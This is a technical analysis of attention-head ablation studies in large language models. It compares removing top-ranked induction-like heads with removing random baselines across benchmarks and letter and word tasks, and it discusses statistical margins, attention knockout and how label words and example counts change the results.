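There is good evidence that a head's location matters. Bair and colleagues found "universal heads", mostly in the first two layers, whose removal damages performance on many tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing either of two heads in the second layer lowered accuracy on mathematics by about 81 points. A random draw from the whole model can include one of these heads, but a layer-matched draw can do so only if some of the top-ranked heads are in the same layer.

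Yin and Steinhardt tested the effect of location directly by taking all the random heads from one chosen layer. If the layer had too few heads, they removed all of them and drew the rest from other layers. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI with 32 heads in each layer, removing 5% of the heads takes out all the heads in one layer and 19 elsewhere. This concentrates the damage far more than a layer-matched draw does, so it tests how much a single layer matters but is a poor substitute for matching.

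The same issue arises in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which studies models that write out their reasoning. It compares removing heads at random with removing "receiver heads", which focus their attention on a few earlier sentences. Receiver heads are more common in later layers, so the random set has to match their layers to separate the effect of this attention pattern from the effect of depth.

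Other designs keep high-scoring heads out of the random set. Bajaj and colleagues exclude the 300 heads with the highest induction scores, which are similar to prefix-matching scores. In Qwen2.5-7B, this leaves 484 of the 784 heads to draw from. The comparison is then between high-scoring and lower-scoring heads, and the random set no longer represents the whole model.

The difference between two removals is easier to interpret alongside the intact model's result, as an experiment by Bajaj and colleagues shows. They gave models 500 words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle, and measured the probability of the word that had come after it in the list. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, this probability was 0.17%. It fell to 0.03% after they removed 100 induction heads but rose to 0.27% after they removed 100 random ones. The rise after random removal therefore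 accounted for over 40% of the difference between the two removals. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the lower-scoring heads counteract the induction heads.

Li and Subramani also draw their control from outside the set they are testing. Their sets, or circuits, contain both attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so the control has the same number of each. A feed-forward block is much larger than a head, and swapping blocks for heads would make the control too mild. They then divide the gap by the intact model's accuracy:

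$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{random}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{circuit}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

A gap of 17 points in a model that scores 80% when intact gives a necessity of 0.21. Dividing the gap by the intact accuracy makes it easier to compare models that start from different accuracies, but it does not correct for chance. On a task with two answers, a model that starts at 60% can lose only 10 points before its accuracy falls to chance.

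### One task, two random baselines

Crosbie and Shutova's two sets of experiments show how much the random result can vary. In their Repetition task, the model classifies sequences of four letters by whether they repeat a pair, as in A B A B. In Recursion, it identifies sequences with a letter followed by another letter three times, and in Centre-embedding, it identifies five-letter sequences that read the same in both directions. In the two word tasks, it sorts pairs of words by category, as with "grape shark". All five tasks have two possible labels, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows ten-shot accuracy in Llama-3-8B with 3% of the heads removed.

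| Task | Intact | Random: zeros, any layer but the last | Random: means, layer-matched | Gap with zeros | Gap with means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 91.2 | 79.7 | 36.9 | 28.2 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 34.3 | 31.7 |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 80.3 | 71.5 | 30.0 | 20.8 |
| Word pairs 1 | 99.4 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 18.7 | 28.9 |
| Word pairs 2 | 99.4 | 97.6 | 97.7 | 20.4 | 30.5 |

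On Repetition, removing heads at random lowered accuracy by 0.1 points in one version and 11.6 in the other. The other two letter tasks show a similar difference, but the word tasks do not. In InternLM2-20B, removing 3% of heads at random lowered accuracy on Repetition by 4.0 points in both versions.

The operator and the source of the random heads changed together, so it is unclear from these figures which caused the difference. Layer matching is a plausible cause, because layers with many induction heads may also contain other heads that help with letter patterns, and a matched draw removes more of those. The operator could also be the cause, although on Repetition it changed the result of ranked removal by only 2.8 points. Running both operators on both kinds of random set would separate the two effects.

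Overlap with the ranked heads may also contribute. Crosbie and Shutova do not say whether a matched draw can include top-ranked heads. If it can, matching makes overlap more likely. For example, if the ranked set has three heads in each of ten 32-head layers, a matched draw would include 2.8 of those 30 heads on average, while a draw of 30 from all 1,024 heads would include 0.9.

Chance alone could also have produced the difference. Each random figure is an average over three draws of heads, and Crosbie and Shutova don't report how much the draws varied. An average of 79.7% on Repetition could mean that all three draws did moderate harm, or that two left accuracy at 91.2% and the third lowered it to 56.7%, close to guessing.

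### How often random heads include top-ranked ones

When a researcher draws $k$ heads at random from $N$, the probability that none of them is among the top $k$ is:

$$P(\text{none})=\binom{N-k}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}$$

For 10 heads out of 1,024, this is the product of ten fractions, from 1014/1024 down to 1005/1015, or about 91%. The probability falls quickly as the sets grow:

| Removal | Heads removed | Average number from the top-ranked set | Chance of including none |
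|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 1% | 10 | 0.10 | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B, 3% | 31 | 0.94 | 38% |
| InternLM2-20B, 1% | 23 | 0.23 | 79% |
| InternLM2-20B, 3% | 69 | 2.07 | 12% |

These figures apply to draws from the whole model. When 3% of heads are removed, most random sets contain at least one top-ranked head, but only about 3% of the heads in a set are top-ranked, on average. If every top-ranked head contributed equally and their effects added up, this overlap would shrink the gap between ranked and random removal by about 3%, or about one point if the gap is 30 points, so excluding the top heads from the draw would make little difference. But if most of the capability depended on a single head, a few random draws would lower accuracy sharply and the rest would barely change it, and the average would depend on how many draws included that head.

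### Test questions and random draws

The limited number of test questions also adds error. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an accuracy of 75% on RTE's 277 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 5 points.

The gap is a difference between two accuracies on the same questions, so its error depends on how often the two damaged models disagree. Let $b$ be the number of questions that the model answers correctly only after random removal, and $c$ the number it answers correctly only after ranked removal. The gap is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is:

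$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Crosbie and Shutova found a gap of about 20 questions, or 7.2 points, on RTE after removing 3% of the heads from Llama-3-8B. For a gap of exactly 20 questions, if $b$ is 30 and $c$ is 10, the standard error is 2.2 points and the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 12 points. If $b$ is 60 and $c$ is 40, the gap is the same, but the standard error is 3.6 points and the interval runs from almost 0 to 14. Readers cannot distinguish these cases from accuracies alone, so a study needs to publish the answers to individual questions or an interval based on them.

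Crosbie and Shutova combine their three choices of solved examples with three random draws of heads, which makes nine runs for each random result. This reduces the error from an unusual choice of examples or heads, but not the error from the choice of questions, because all nine runs use the same 277 questions.

Three draws of heads can give only a rough idea of what random removal does. When Bair and colleagues removed five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. They generally use three seeds, and with three draws a 95% confidence interval around that average would extend about 14 points in either direction, assuming the results are normally distributed. On BoolQ the average fall was 0.5 points and the standard deviation 0.1, so three draws give a much more precise estimate there.

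Rare but severe damage is especially easy to miss. A random draw of 31 heads from Llama-3.1-8B has about a 6% chance of including one of the two second-layer heads whose individual removal lowers the mathematics score by 81 points. Three draws would miss both heads 83% of the time, and random removal might then look harmless. If one of the three draws included such a head and the score fell by the same 81 points, that draw would add about 27 points to the average fall.

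Doing more harm than three random removals is weak evidence that the top-ranked heads matter more. If they were no more important than any other set, removing them would still do the most harm one time in four. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 random draws. Agreement across many benchmarks adds less evidence than it seems to, because Crosbie and Shutova list the same three seeds for drawing heads throughout. If the seeds produce the same sets each time, an unusually harmless set makes the gap look larger on every task.

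The size of the difference is also evidence. If accuracy falls by 2 or 3 points when each of three random sets is removed and by 40 when the ranked set is removed, chance is an unlikely explanation. Readers need the three individual results to judge this, because one random set can do as much harm as the ranked set without the average showing it. Testing more random sets is also feasible. On BoolQ, testing 19 of them takes about 62,000 prompts, a small fraction of the number needed to score every head one at a time.

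## Accuracy after removing 1% and 3% of heads

Crosbie and Shutova published their work in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. In their main experiment on Llama-3-8B, they used mean ablation to remove the 10 or 31 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. They compared the results with those from three random draws of each size, matched by layer.

Each prompt had ten examples, split evenly between the two labels. The labels were Yes and No on every benchmark except SST-2. SST-2 used Positive and Negative because the model had done poorly on it with Yes and No when the prompt had no examples.

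### Six benchmarks with ordinary labels

The table shows ten-shot accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Intact | 1% ranked | 1% random | Gap at 1% | 3% ranked | 3% random | Gap at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 79.6 | 78.2 | 77.1 | −1.1 | 69.9 | 75.6 | 5.7 |
| RTE | 79.4 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 4.7 | 67.8 | 74.9 | 7.1 |
| SST-2 | 94.6 | 92.5 | 94.6 | 2.1 | 93.7 | 94.4 | 0.7 |
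| SUBJ | 74.7 | 60.7 | 73.2 | 12.5 | 60.3 | 69.9 | 9.6 |
| WiC | 61.6 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 2.2 | 55.8 | 58.2 | 2.4 |
| ETHOS | 80.2 | 79.8 | 77.7 | −2.1 | 80.6 | 77.9 | −2.7 |

Averaged over the six benchmarks, removing the top-ranked 1% of heads lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and removing 3% lowered it by 7.0. Random removal lowered it by 1.8 and 3.2 points, respectively. The average gap is only 3 to 4 points, and most of it comes from SUBJ, RTE and, at 3%, BoolQ.

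The largest effect was on SUBJ, where removing the top ten heads lowered accuracy by 14.0 points, more than half of the intact model's 24.7-point advantage over guessing. Removing ten random heads from the same layers lowered it by 1.5 points. Removing another 21 heads by rank barely changed accuracy, but random removal lowered it more at 3% than at 1%, so the gap between ranked and random removal shrank.

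BoolQ shows the opposite pattern. Removing the top ten heads hardly changed accuracy, and removing ten random heads lowered it slightly more. Removing the top 31 heads lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, compared with 4.0 points for 31 random heads. The heads ranked 11th to 31st may matter more for BoolQ than the top ten, or they may have compensated for the top ten until they were removed too. A model that always gives the more common answer scores about 62% on BoolQ, so the 9.7-point fall cut the model's margin above that baseline by more than half, from about 17 points to about 8.

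On WiC, the intact model was only 11.6 points better than guessing. Removing 3% of heads by rank halved that advantage, and removing them at random reduced it by 3.4 points. Accuracy on SST-2 never fell by more than 2.1 points.

On ETHOS, random removal lowered accuracy more than ranked removal at both sizes. Without its top-ranked heads, the model stayed within 0.4 points of its intact accuracy, so those heads do not seem necessary for this task when the labels are Yes and No. But when Crosbie and Shutova replaced those labels with Foo and Bar, removing the same ten heads lowered accuracy by 18.9 points.

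Crosbie and Shutova name ETHOS as the only benchmark where removing 1% of heads by rank was not considerably worse than removing 1% at random. On ten-shot accuracy, BoolQ is a second exception. Their result differs because they compare changes in ICL benefit, which is ten-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy. Random removal lowered BoolQ's zero-shot accuracy by 5.9 points, which made the examples in the prompt look more useful.

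The most dramatic reported figure, a 113% decline on SST-2, uses the same measure. The intact model gained only 2.2 points from the examples. After 1% of heads were removed by rank, it did 0.3 points worse with examples than without, so the 113% decline is a drop of 2.5 points in the gain from examples.

### Which gaps are large enough to trust

Crosbie and Shutova report no error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the standard error of the difference between two models along with their scores. Readers have to estimate this standard error if they don't have the models' answers to individual questions.

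Sida Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two models is about as large as the standard error of a single accuracy, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If the two models are about equally accurate, this implies a correlation of 0.5 between their answers. By this rule, the standard error for RTE at 3%, with an accuracy of about 71% on 277 questions, is 2.7 points. The two damaged models would have to disagree on about 58 questions for the standard error to be that large.

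The rule is probably conservative here. The damaged models are copies of one model with different heads missing, so their answers may match more often than those of two separately trained models. Averaging over several choices of examples also reduces the noise.

Crosbie and Shutova's earlier experiment with zeros is a second check because it used the same ranked heads and benchmarks but different random sets. The table compares its gaps with those in the main experiment and adds a 95% margin based on Wang's rule.

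| Benchmark | Gap at 1%, means | Gap at 1%, zeros | Gap at 3%, means | Gap at 3%, zeros | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −1.1 | −0.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | ±1.5 |
| RTE | 4.7 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 9.8 | ±5.2 |
| SST-2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 | ±1.6 |
| SUBJ | 12.5 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 9.3 | Unknown test size |
| WiC | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | ±3.8 |
| ETHOS | −2.1 | 0.7 | −2.7 | −3.6 | Unknown test size |

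The SUBJ gaps are large enough to trust at both sizes. Under the same rule, a 12.5-point gap would exceed its margin with as few as 55 questions, and a 9.6-point gap with about 95. The gaps on BoolQ and RTE at 3% also exceed their margins in both versions.

The RTE gap at 1% is just below the 95% margin. On SST-2, the gap at 1% is slightly above the margin, but it amounts to about 18 reviews and shrinks when more heads are removed. With twelve gaps in each version, one could easily cross the margin by chance. All the WiC gaps are within the margin.

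The reversal on ETHOS is also uncertain. A gap of −2.7 points would exceed its margin of error only with a test set of about 870 comments or more, and at 1% the sign of the gap differs between the two versions. The results better support the claim that removing the top-ranked heads has little effect on ETHOS accuracy than the claim that removing random heads has a larger effect.

These margins account for the choice of questions but not for the choice of random heads. Bair and colleagues removed five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B and found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell by 2.8 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, accuracy fell by 0.8 points with a standard deviation of 0.5. If WiC accuracy varied as much between random draws of heads as ARC-Challenge accuracy did, the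 average of three draws would have a standard error of 2 points, about the size of the WiC gap.

The averages partly constrain the results of the individual draws. On SUBJ at 1%, the three random draws lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on average, or 4.5 in total. If one of them had lowered it by 14.0 points, as ranked removal did, the other two would have had to raise it by almost 5 points each, which is unlikely. On BoolQ at 3%, the total is 12.0 points, so one draw could have matched the ranked loss of 9.7 while the other two lowered accuracy by about 1 point each. The same is possible for RTE at 3%. SUBJ at 1% is therefore the strongest result across the six benchmarks. On BoolQ and RTE, ranked removal did more harm than the average random draw, but perhaps not more than every draw.

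### Patterns of letters and words

A model can often answer a benchmark question without any examples, because it can infer the task from the question and the words Yes and No. In Crosbie and Shutova's letter and word tasks, the examples are the only source of the answer, because the instruction is only to classify each sequence. In Repetition, for instance, "P L P L" is labelled Foo and "M B K O" is labelled Bar. Without examples, the intact model scores about 50% on the tasks with two labels.

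In the two-label word tasks, Crosbie and Shutova excluded examples that shared a word with the question, so "mango monkey" could not appear before "mango shark". The model therefore has to match categories instead of copying the label of an identical word. The four-label versions mix the categories in four combinations, so guessing scores 25%. They use 20 examples, while all the other tasks in the table use ten.

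| Task | Intact | 1% ranked | 1% random | Gap at 1% | 3% ranked | Gap at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 26.2 | 51.5 | 28.2 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 18.6 | 52.9 | 31.7 |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 21.6 | 50.7 | 20.8 |
| Word pairs 1 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 3.1 | 69.4 | 28.9 |
| Word pairs 2 | 99.4 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 3.9 | 67.2 | 30.5 |
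| Word pairs 1, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 21.3 | 40.8 | 30.6 |
| Word pairs 2, four labels | 81.3 | 55.9 | 76.0 | 20.1 | 42.3 | 26.3 |

Removing ten heads by rank lowered accuracy on Repetition by 31.6 points, compared with an average of 5.4 for three random draws. This gap is about twice the largest gap on the benchmarks. Wang's rule gives a margin of about 4 points for the 500 sequences in each letter task, which is too small to explain the gap. Variation between the random draws cannot explain it either. If one draw had lowered accuracy by 31.6 points, the other two would have had to raise it to about 99% for the average loss to be 5.4.

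Part of the contrast with the benchmarks may come from the ranking. Prefix matching picks out heads that respond to repeated tokens, and the letter tasks use short sequences in a rigid layout, some with repeated letters. The two-label word tasks are a harder test, because no example shares a word with the question. On those tasks, removing ten heads lowered accuracy by only 3 to 5 points, but removing 31 lowered it by 30 to 32. The top-ranked heads therefore matter even when the model has to match categories instead of exact words.

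Crosbie and Shutova's text is out of step with their tables in several places:

- They write that ranked removal lowers ten-shot accuracy on the two-label word tasks by up to 18.3 points. Their table gives 32.2, and 18.3 is the largest loss from the attention-knockout test on those tasks.
- Their abstract reports falls of up to about 32% that bring performance close to random. The fall of 31.6 points on Repetition left accuracy almost 10 points above guessing. Accuracy came close to 50% on that task only at 3%, where the fall was 39.8 points.
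- They write that random removal consistently did more harm at 3% than at 1%. With five examples, accuracy on Recursion was higher at 3%.

The tables also contain small errors, but these don't affect which gaps are large. The intact model's ten-shot accuracy on RTE appears once as 79.3, although the differences beside it fit only 79.4. In the version with zeros, a rise of 0.9 points on ETHOS appears as a fall of 1.1.

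An accuracy near 50% on a two-label task could mean that the model guesses or that it gives the same answer every time. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, rebuilt the five two-label tasks for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B and counted correct answers separately for each class. They also drew the Bar pairs in the word tasks from several unrelated combinations, because the original pairs have a fixed pattern of their own, such as furniture with a profession.

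On Repetition, removing the top 3% of heads by prefix matching lowered the model's accuracy on repeated sequences by 77 points and raised its accuracy on random sequences by 14.5. On the other four tasks, accuracy also fell on sequences with the pattern, by 53 to 77 points, and rose on the rest, by 3 to 38. The damaged model was therefore heavily biased towards Bar. Because the classes were equally large, overall accuracy on Repetition fell by about 31 points, somewhat less than Crosbie and Shutova's 39.8.

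Doan and colleagues took the model's next token as its answer, so any token other than the right label counted as an error. They found broken outputs after removing heads, which may account for part of the fall in accuracy. When they removed random heads together with random units of the feed-forward blocks, accuracy on sequences with the pattern hardly changed. In their text, they attribute the collapse to removing three heads, but the losses they quote match those in their table for removing 3%, which is 31 heads.

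### Blocking only the induction pattern

Removing a head stops everything it does, so we can't tell from the losses above which of its activities mattered. Crosbie and Shutova found a recurring attention pattern in the five heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. In the highest-scoring head, which is in layer 15, the final colon of a word-pair prompt attended mostly to the labels in the examples, especially the correct one. A token from the word "grape" attended to the words that had followed earlier fruits.

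They then tested whether the model depends on this pattern, using a method called attention knockout. The ranked heads keep running, but selected tokens can no longer attend to selected earlier tokens. Suppose that a prompt contains "grape rabbit: Foo" and "couch artist: Bar" and ends with "fig panda:". In each ranked head, the test blocks two kinds of link, among others:

1. "Fig" cannot attend to "rabbit", because "rabbit" followed another fruit.
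2. The final colon cannot attend to "Foo" or "Bar", because each of them followed an earlier colon.

The same rule applies to labels and line breaks. In the letter tasks, Crosbie and Shutova applied it only to labels, line breaks and colons, not to matching letters.

To block a link, they set its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. The softmax then scales up the remaining weights so that they still add up to 1. If $B_c$ is the set of tokens that token $c$ can no longer attend to, the new weight on any other token $j$ is:

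$$a'_{c,j}=\frac{a_{c,j}}{1-\sum_{r\in B_c}a_{c,r}}$$

The table shows how many points of accuracy Llama-3-8B lost when Crosbie and Shutova removed the top 3% of heads, with either replacement, and when they blocked only the pattern in those heads.

| Task | Removal, means | Removal, zeros | Knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 39.8 | 37.0 | 32.6 |
| Recursion | 38.6 | 33.4 | 32.6 |
| Centre-embedding | 29.7 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
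| Word pairs 1 | 30.0 | 20.2 | 17.2 |
| Word pairs 2 | 32.2 | 22.2 | 18.3 |
| Word pairs 1, four labels | 37.5 | 33.5 | 33.1 |
| Word pairs 2, four labels | 39.0 | 34.8 | 33.8 |

The accuracy loss from blocking the pattern was 82% to 99% of the loss from removal with zeros. On the two-label word tasks, it was only 57% of the loss from removal with means, but removal with means lowered accuracy there by about 10 points more than removal with zeros. Some of that extra loss probably comes from inserting an unsuitable average, not from losing what the heads normally do. At 1% of heads, blocking the pattern lowered accuracy on Repetition by 26.0 points, compared with 31.6 for removal with means.

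These similar losses suggest that the top-ranked heads matter mainly because of the blocked links. If they had mattered mainly because they carried other information, such as the general topic of the prompt, blocking a few links would have done much less harm than removing the heads. In the letter tasks, an induction head at the second X in "X H X H" can attend to the H that followed the first X, which would help it detect the repetition. Knockout left that link open, yet accuracy still fell by 32.6 points. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from blocking links to the structure of the examples, including their labels, rather than from a failure to notice the repeated letters.

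The test does not show that the heads find the right label by induction. It blocks the final colon's access to every label in the examples, not just the correct one, so it would also disable a head that reads labels in some other way, as function-vector heads may do.

Rescaling the weights is another complication. Suppose that a head at the final colon puts 70% of its attention on the labels, 20% on the marker at the start of the text and 10% elsewhere. After the block, 67% goes to the marker and 33% elsewhere, so the head writes an unusual mixture into the residual stream instead of writing nothing. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) sets the outputs of heads to zero partly to avoid this effect. Rescaling may help explain why knockout did more harm than removal in InternLM2-20B.

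Crosbie and Shutova report no experiments that block an equal amount of attention to other tokens in the same heads, or that block the induction pattern in random heads, so some of the loss may come from disturbing attention in general. They also ran the knockout only on the letter and word tasks. On SUBJ, BoolQ and RTE, their results show that removing the top-ranked heads does more harm than removing random heads does on average, but not which of those heads' attention links the model needed.

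## Number of examples and choice of label words

Removing heads can lower ten-shot accuracy by making the model learn less from the examples or by making it worse at reading and answering questions. Crosbie and Shutova repeated their removals with zero and five examples in the prompt, which helps separate the two causes. Removing a head that the model needs for reading and answering should lower accuracy at every shot count, while removing one that it needs only for using examples should not affect zero-shot accuracy.

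### BoolQ with zero, five and ten examples

BoolQ suits this test because Llama-3-8B can do the task without examples, so its accuracy has plenty of room to fall at every shot count. The table shows accuracy in per cent after mean ablation of 3% of the heads.

| Examples | Intact | Ranked removal | Random removal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 75.7 | 70.5 | −5.2 |
| 5 | 79.8 | 73.6 | 76.5 | 2.9 |
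| 10 | 79.6 | 69.9 | 75.6 | 5.7 |

With no examples, removing the 31 top-ranked heads did less harm than removing 31 random heads from the same layers. With five examples, removing the top-ranked heads did more harm, and with ten the gap widened.

In a zero-shot BoolQ prompt, the model still has to find the relevant fact in a passage and use it to answer a question with Yes or No. Removing the top-ranked heads lowered accuracy on that task by only 2.1 points, so they contribute little to it. When the prompt contained ten solved examples, removing the same heads lowered accuracy by 9.7 points. Models with random heads removed did better with examples than without, so the larger drop can't be explained by longer prompts being harder for any model with missing heads.

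The intact model gains only 1.8 points from the ten examples, much less than the 9.7 it loses to ranked removal. After ranked removal, the examples are harmful: the model scores 69.9% with them and 75.7% without. One possible reason is that a ten-shot prompt contains ten other passages with their own questions and answers, and the removed heads may help the model keep these apart from the passage it is being asked about. Crosbie and Shutova report no test with ten passages and no answers, which would show whether the labels or the extra text lower accuracy.

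The reversal also appears when the removed heads' outputs are replaced with zeros instead of means, with gaps of −3.3, 4.2 and 6.6 points. It is much weaker when only 1% of the heads are removed and replaced with means, with gaps of −4.8, 0.3 and −1.1 points.

The zero-shot random result is the least certain part of this comparison. A zero-shot prompt has no examples to vary, so each random figure averages only three runs, one for each draw of heads. With 1% of heads removed, the average loss of 5.9 points could come from a single draw that lowered accuracy to about 60% while the other two left it unchanged. A model would score roughly 60% by always giving the more common answer. Bair and colleagues lost only about half a point on BoolQ when they removed five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B. The small zero-shot loss after ranked removal does not depend on a random draw, so it is firmer evidence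 that the top-ranked heads matter little for reading and answering.

### The other benchmarks

The next table gives the intact model's accuracy with zero and five examples, and the gap at 3% for all three shot counts.

| Benchmark | Intact, 0 examples | Intact, 5 examples | Gap, 0 examples | Gap, 5 examples | Gap, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 77.8 | 79.8 | −5.2 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| RTE | 71.1 | 79.5 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
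| SST-2 | 92.4 | 93.9 | −1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| SUBJ | 52.6 | 58.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 9.6 |
| WiC | 51.4 | 59.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| ETHOS | 70.0 | 82.5 | 3.2 | −8.1 | −2.7 |

On SUBJ, the gap is small until the prompt has ten examples. The intact model is close to chance with no examples and only 8 points above chance with five, so its accuracy could not fall much whichever heads were removed. The result shows that the top-ranked heads matter when the model has learned the task from examples, but not that they are unimportant for reading the sentence. The same is true of WiC.

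The results on RTE differ from those on BoolQ. Ranked removal of 3% of heads lowered accuracy by 4.7 points with no examples, 8.4 with five and 11.6 with ten, so about 40% of the ten-shot loss occurred even without examples. Some of the top-ranked heads may help with the task itself. An RTE hypothesis often repeats words from its premise, and heads that attend to earlier occurrences of a word could help the model compare the two. The gap between ranked and random removal grew by only 2 points from zero to ten examples, or five or six questions out of 277. In the version with zeros, it grew from −0.4 to 9.8 points, mostly because removing the random heads in that version did more harm at zero shots and less at ten.

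The gap grows more clearly for InternLM2-20B on both benchmarks. At 3%, it rose from −1.7 to 3.6 to 8.3 points on SUBJ, and from 0.4 to 2.9 to 3.6 on RTE.

On ETHOS, removing 3% of attention heads at random lowered Llama-3-8B's five-shot accuracy by 10.2 points, while removing them by rank lowered it by 2.1 points. More examples do not make the top-ranked heads matter more on this benchmark, at least when the labels are Yes and No.

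### A growing gap can mean that there is more to lose

In the letter and word tasks, the intact model starts at the level of guessing, so its accuracy rises steeply as examples are added. On Repetition, Llama-3-8B scored 67.3% with five examples and 91.3% with ten. Removing the top-ranked 3% of heads lowered accuracy by 17.3 points with five examples and 39.8 with ten, and the gap between ranked and random removal grew from 12.6 to 28.2 points. Ranked removal eliminated 100% of the model's advantage over guessing with five examples and 96% with ten, so the heads were about equally necessary at both shot counts. The gap was larger with ten examples because the intact model had learned more.

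Doan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging their results for the two classes gives a Repetition gap of 12.8 points with five examples and 27.4 with ten, and the gap also grew on their other four tasks. Their separate figures for each class show that the class the model favoured depended on how many heads were removed. With ten examples, removing 1% of heads by rank lowered accuracy on random sequences by 44 points and hardly affected accuracy on repeated ones, so the model favoured Foo. Removing 3% made it favour Bar instead.

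More examples can also make a model less sensitive to losing heads. When Crosbie and Shutova removed 1% of heads by rank from Llama-3-8B, accuracy on the first word task fell by 11.0 points with five examples but only 3.2 with ten. In InternLM2-20B, with 3% of heads removed, the gap shrank from 16.1 to 7.2 points on that task and from 14.9 to 4.6 on the second word task. With ten examples, the intact models score between 95% and 100% on these tasks. The margin between the two labels is probably wide, so moderate damage changes fewer answers.

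These cases make BoolQ more valuable. The intact model's accuracy on BoolQ is almost the same at zero and ten shots, so a rise in that accuracy cannot explain why the gap grows.

### ICL benefit

Crosbie and Shutova summarise the effect of each removal as a percentage change in the ICL benefit, $B$:

$$B=\mathrm{Acc}_{10}-\mathrm{Acc}_{0},\qquad \text{change}=100\times\frac{B_{\text{ablated}}-B_{\text{intact}}}{B_{\text{intact}}}$$

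On SUBJ, the intact Llama-3-8B scores 52.6% without examples and 74.7% with ten, a benefit of 22.1 points. After ranked removal of 1% of heads, it scores 52.7% and 60.7%, so the benefit falls to 8.0 points, a 63.8% reduction. After random removal, the benefit is 19.5 points, an 11.8% reduction. The percentages are a fair summary here because the intact model's benefit is large and zero-shot accuracy barely changes.

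The table gives the benefit in points for all six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Intact | 1% ranked | 1% random | 3% ranked | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 22.1 | 8.0 | 19.5 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| WiC | 10.2 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| ETHOS | 10.2 | 10.6 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 7.9 |
| RTE | 8.3 | 5.4 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| SST-2 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| BoolQ | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.2 | −5.8 | 5.1 |

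The 113% loss on SST-2 is unreliable because it is a percentage of a small benefit. One point of accuracy, or about nine reviews, is 45% of the benefit on SST-2 but less than 5% of the benefit on SUBJ. The SST-2 loss also varies erratically, falling to 68% when three times as many heads were removed by rank.

BoolQ shows a second problem. Randomly removing 1% of heads raised the benefit by 189% because zero-shot accuracy fell further than ten-shot accuracy. By the same calculation, removing 3% by rank reduced the benefit by 422%. Similarly, in InternLM2-20B on WSC, random removal seemed to reduce the benefit more than ranked removal did, partly because it raised zero-shot accuracy.

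Comparing the benefit after the two kinds of removal amounts to comparing two gaps:

$$B_{\text{random}}-B_{\text{ranked}}=\mathrm{Gap}_{10}-\mathrm{Gap}_{0}$$

For BoolQ at 3%, this is 5.7 − (−5.2), or 10.9 points. Almost half of the difference comes from the zero-shot gap, which depends on the uncertain zero-shot result for random heads. Reporting both gaps makes this visible.

Crosbie and Shutova argue that ranked removal harms ten-shot accuracy more than zero-shot accuracy on every benchmark except ETHOS, and that random removal shows no such pattern. Their figures for Llama-3-8B support the first claim better than the second. Removing 3% of heads at random also lowered ten-shot accuracy more than zero-shot accuracy on four of the six benchmarks (SUBJ, RTE, WiC and ETHOS). Some of the extra ten-shot loss therefore reflects a general fragility of few-shot performance, and only the loss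 beyond that caused by random removal is evidence that the top-ranked heads matter.

### Answering with Foo and Bar

Changing the label words can also make a model depend on its examples. If Foo stands for one answer and Bar for the other, the model can still use its knowledge of, say, what makes a review positive, but it has to learn from the prompt which word stands for which answer.

The table shows ten-shot accuracy with these unrelated labels. Crosbie and Shutova tested removals only where the intact model did better than guessing, which left three benchmarks for Llama-3-8B.

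| Model | Benchmark | Intact | 1% ranked | 1% random | 3% ranked | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | SST-2 | 94.0 | 70.7 | 93.0 | 70.5 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | SUBJ | 69.8 | 49.7 | 65.2 | 52.8 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | ETHOS | 70.3 | 51.4 | 62.3 | 56.5 | 63.0 |
| InternLM2-20B | BoolQ | 80.7 | 70.1 | 79.5 | 63.6 | 78.8 |
| InternLM2-20B | RTE | 80.1 | 61.7 | 77.7 | 59.8 | 81.6 |
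| InternLM2-20B | ETHOS | 82.5 | 68.3 | 76.7 | 68.6 | 76.4 |
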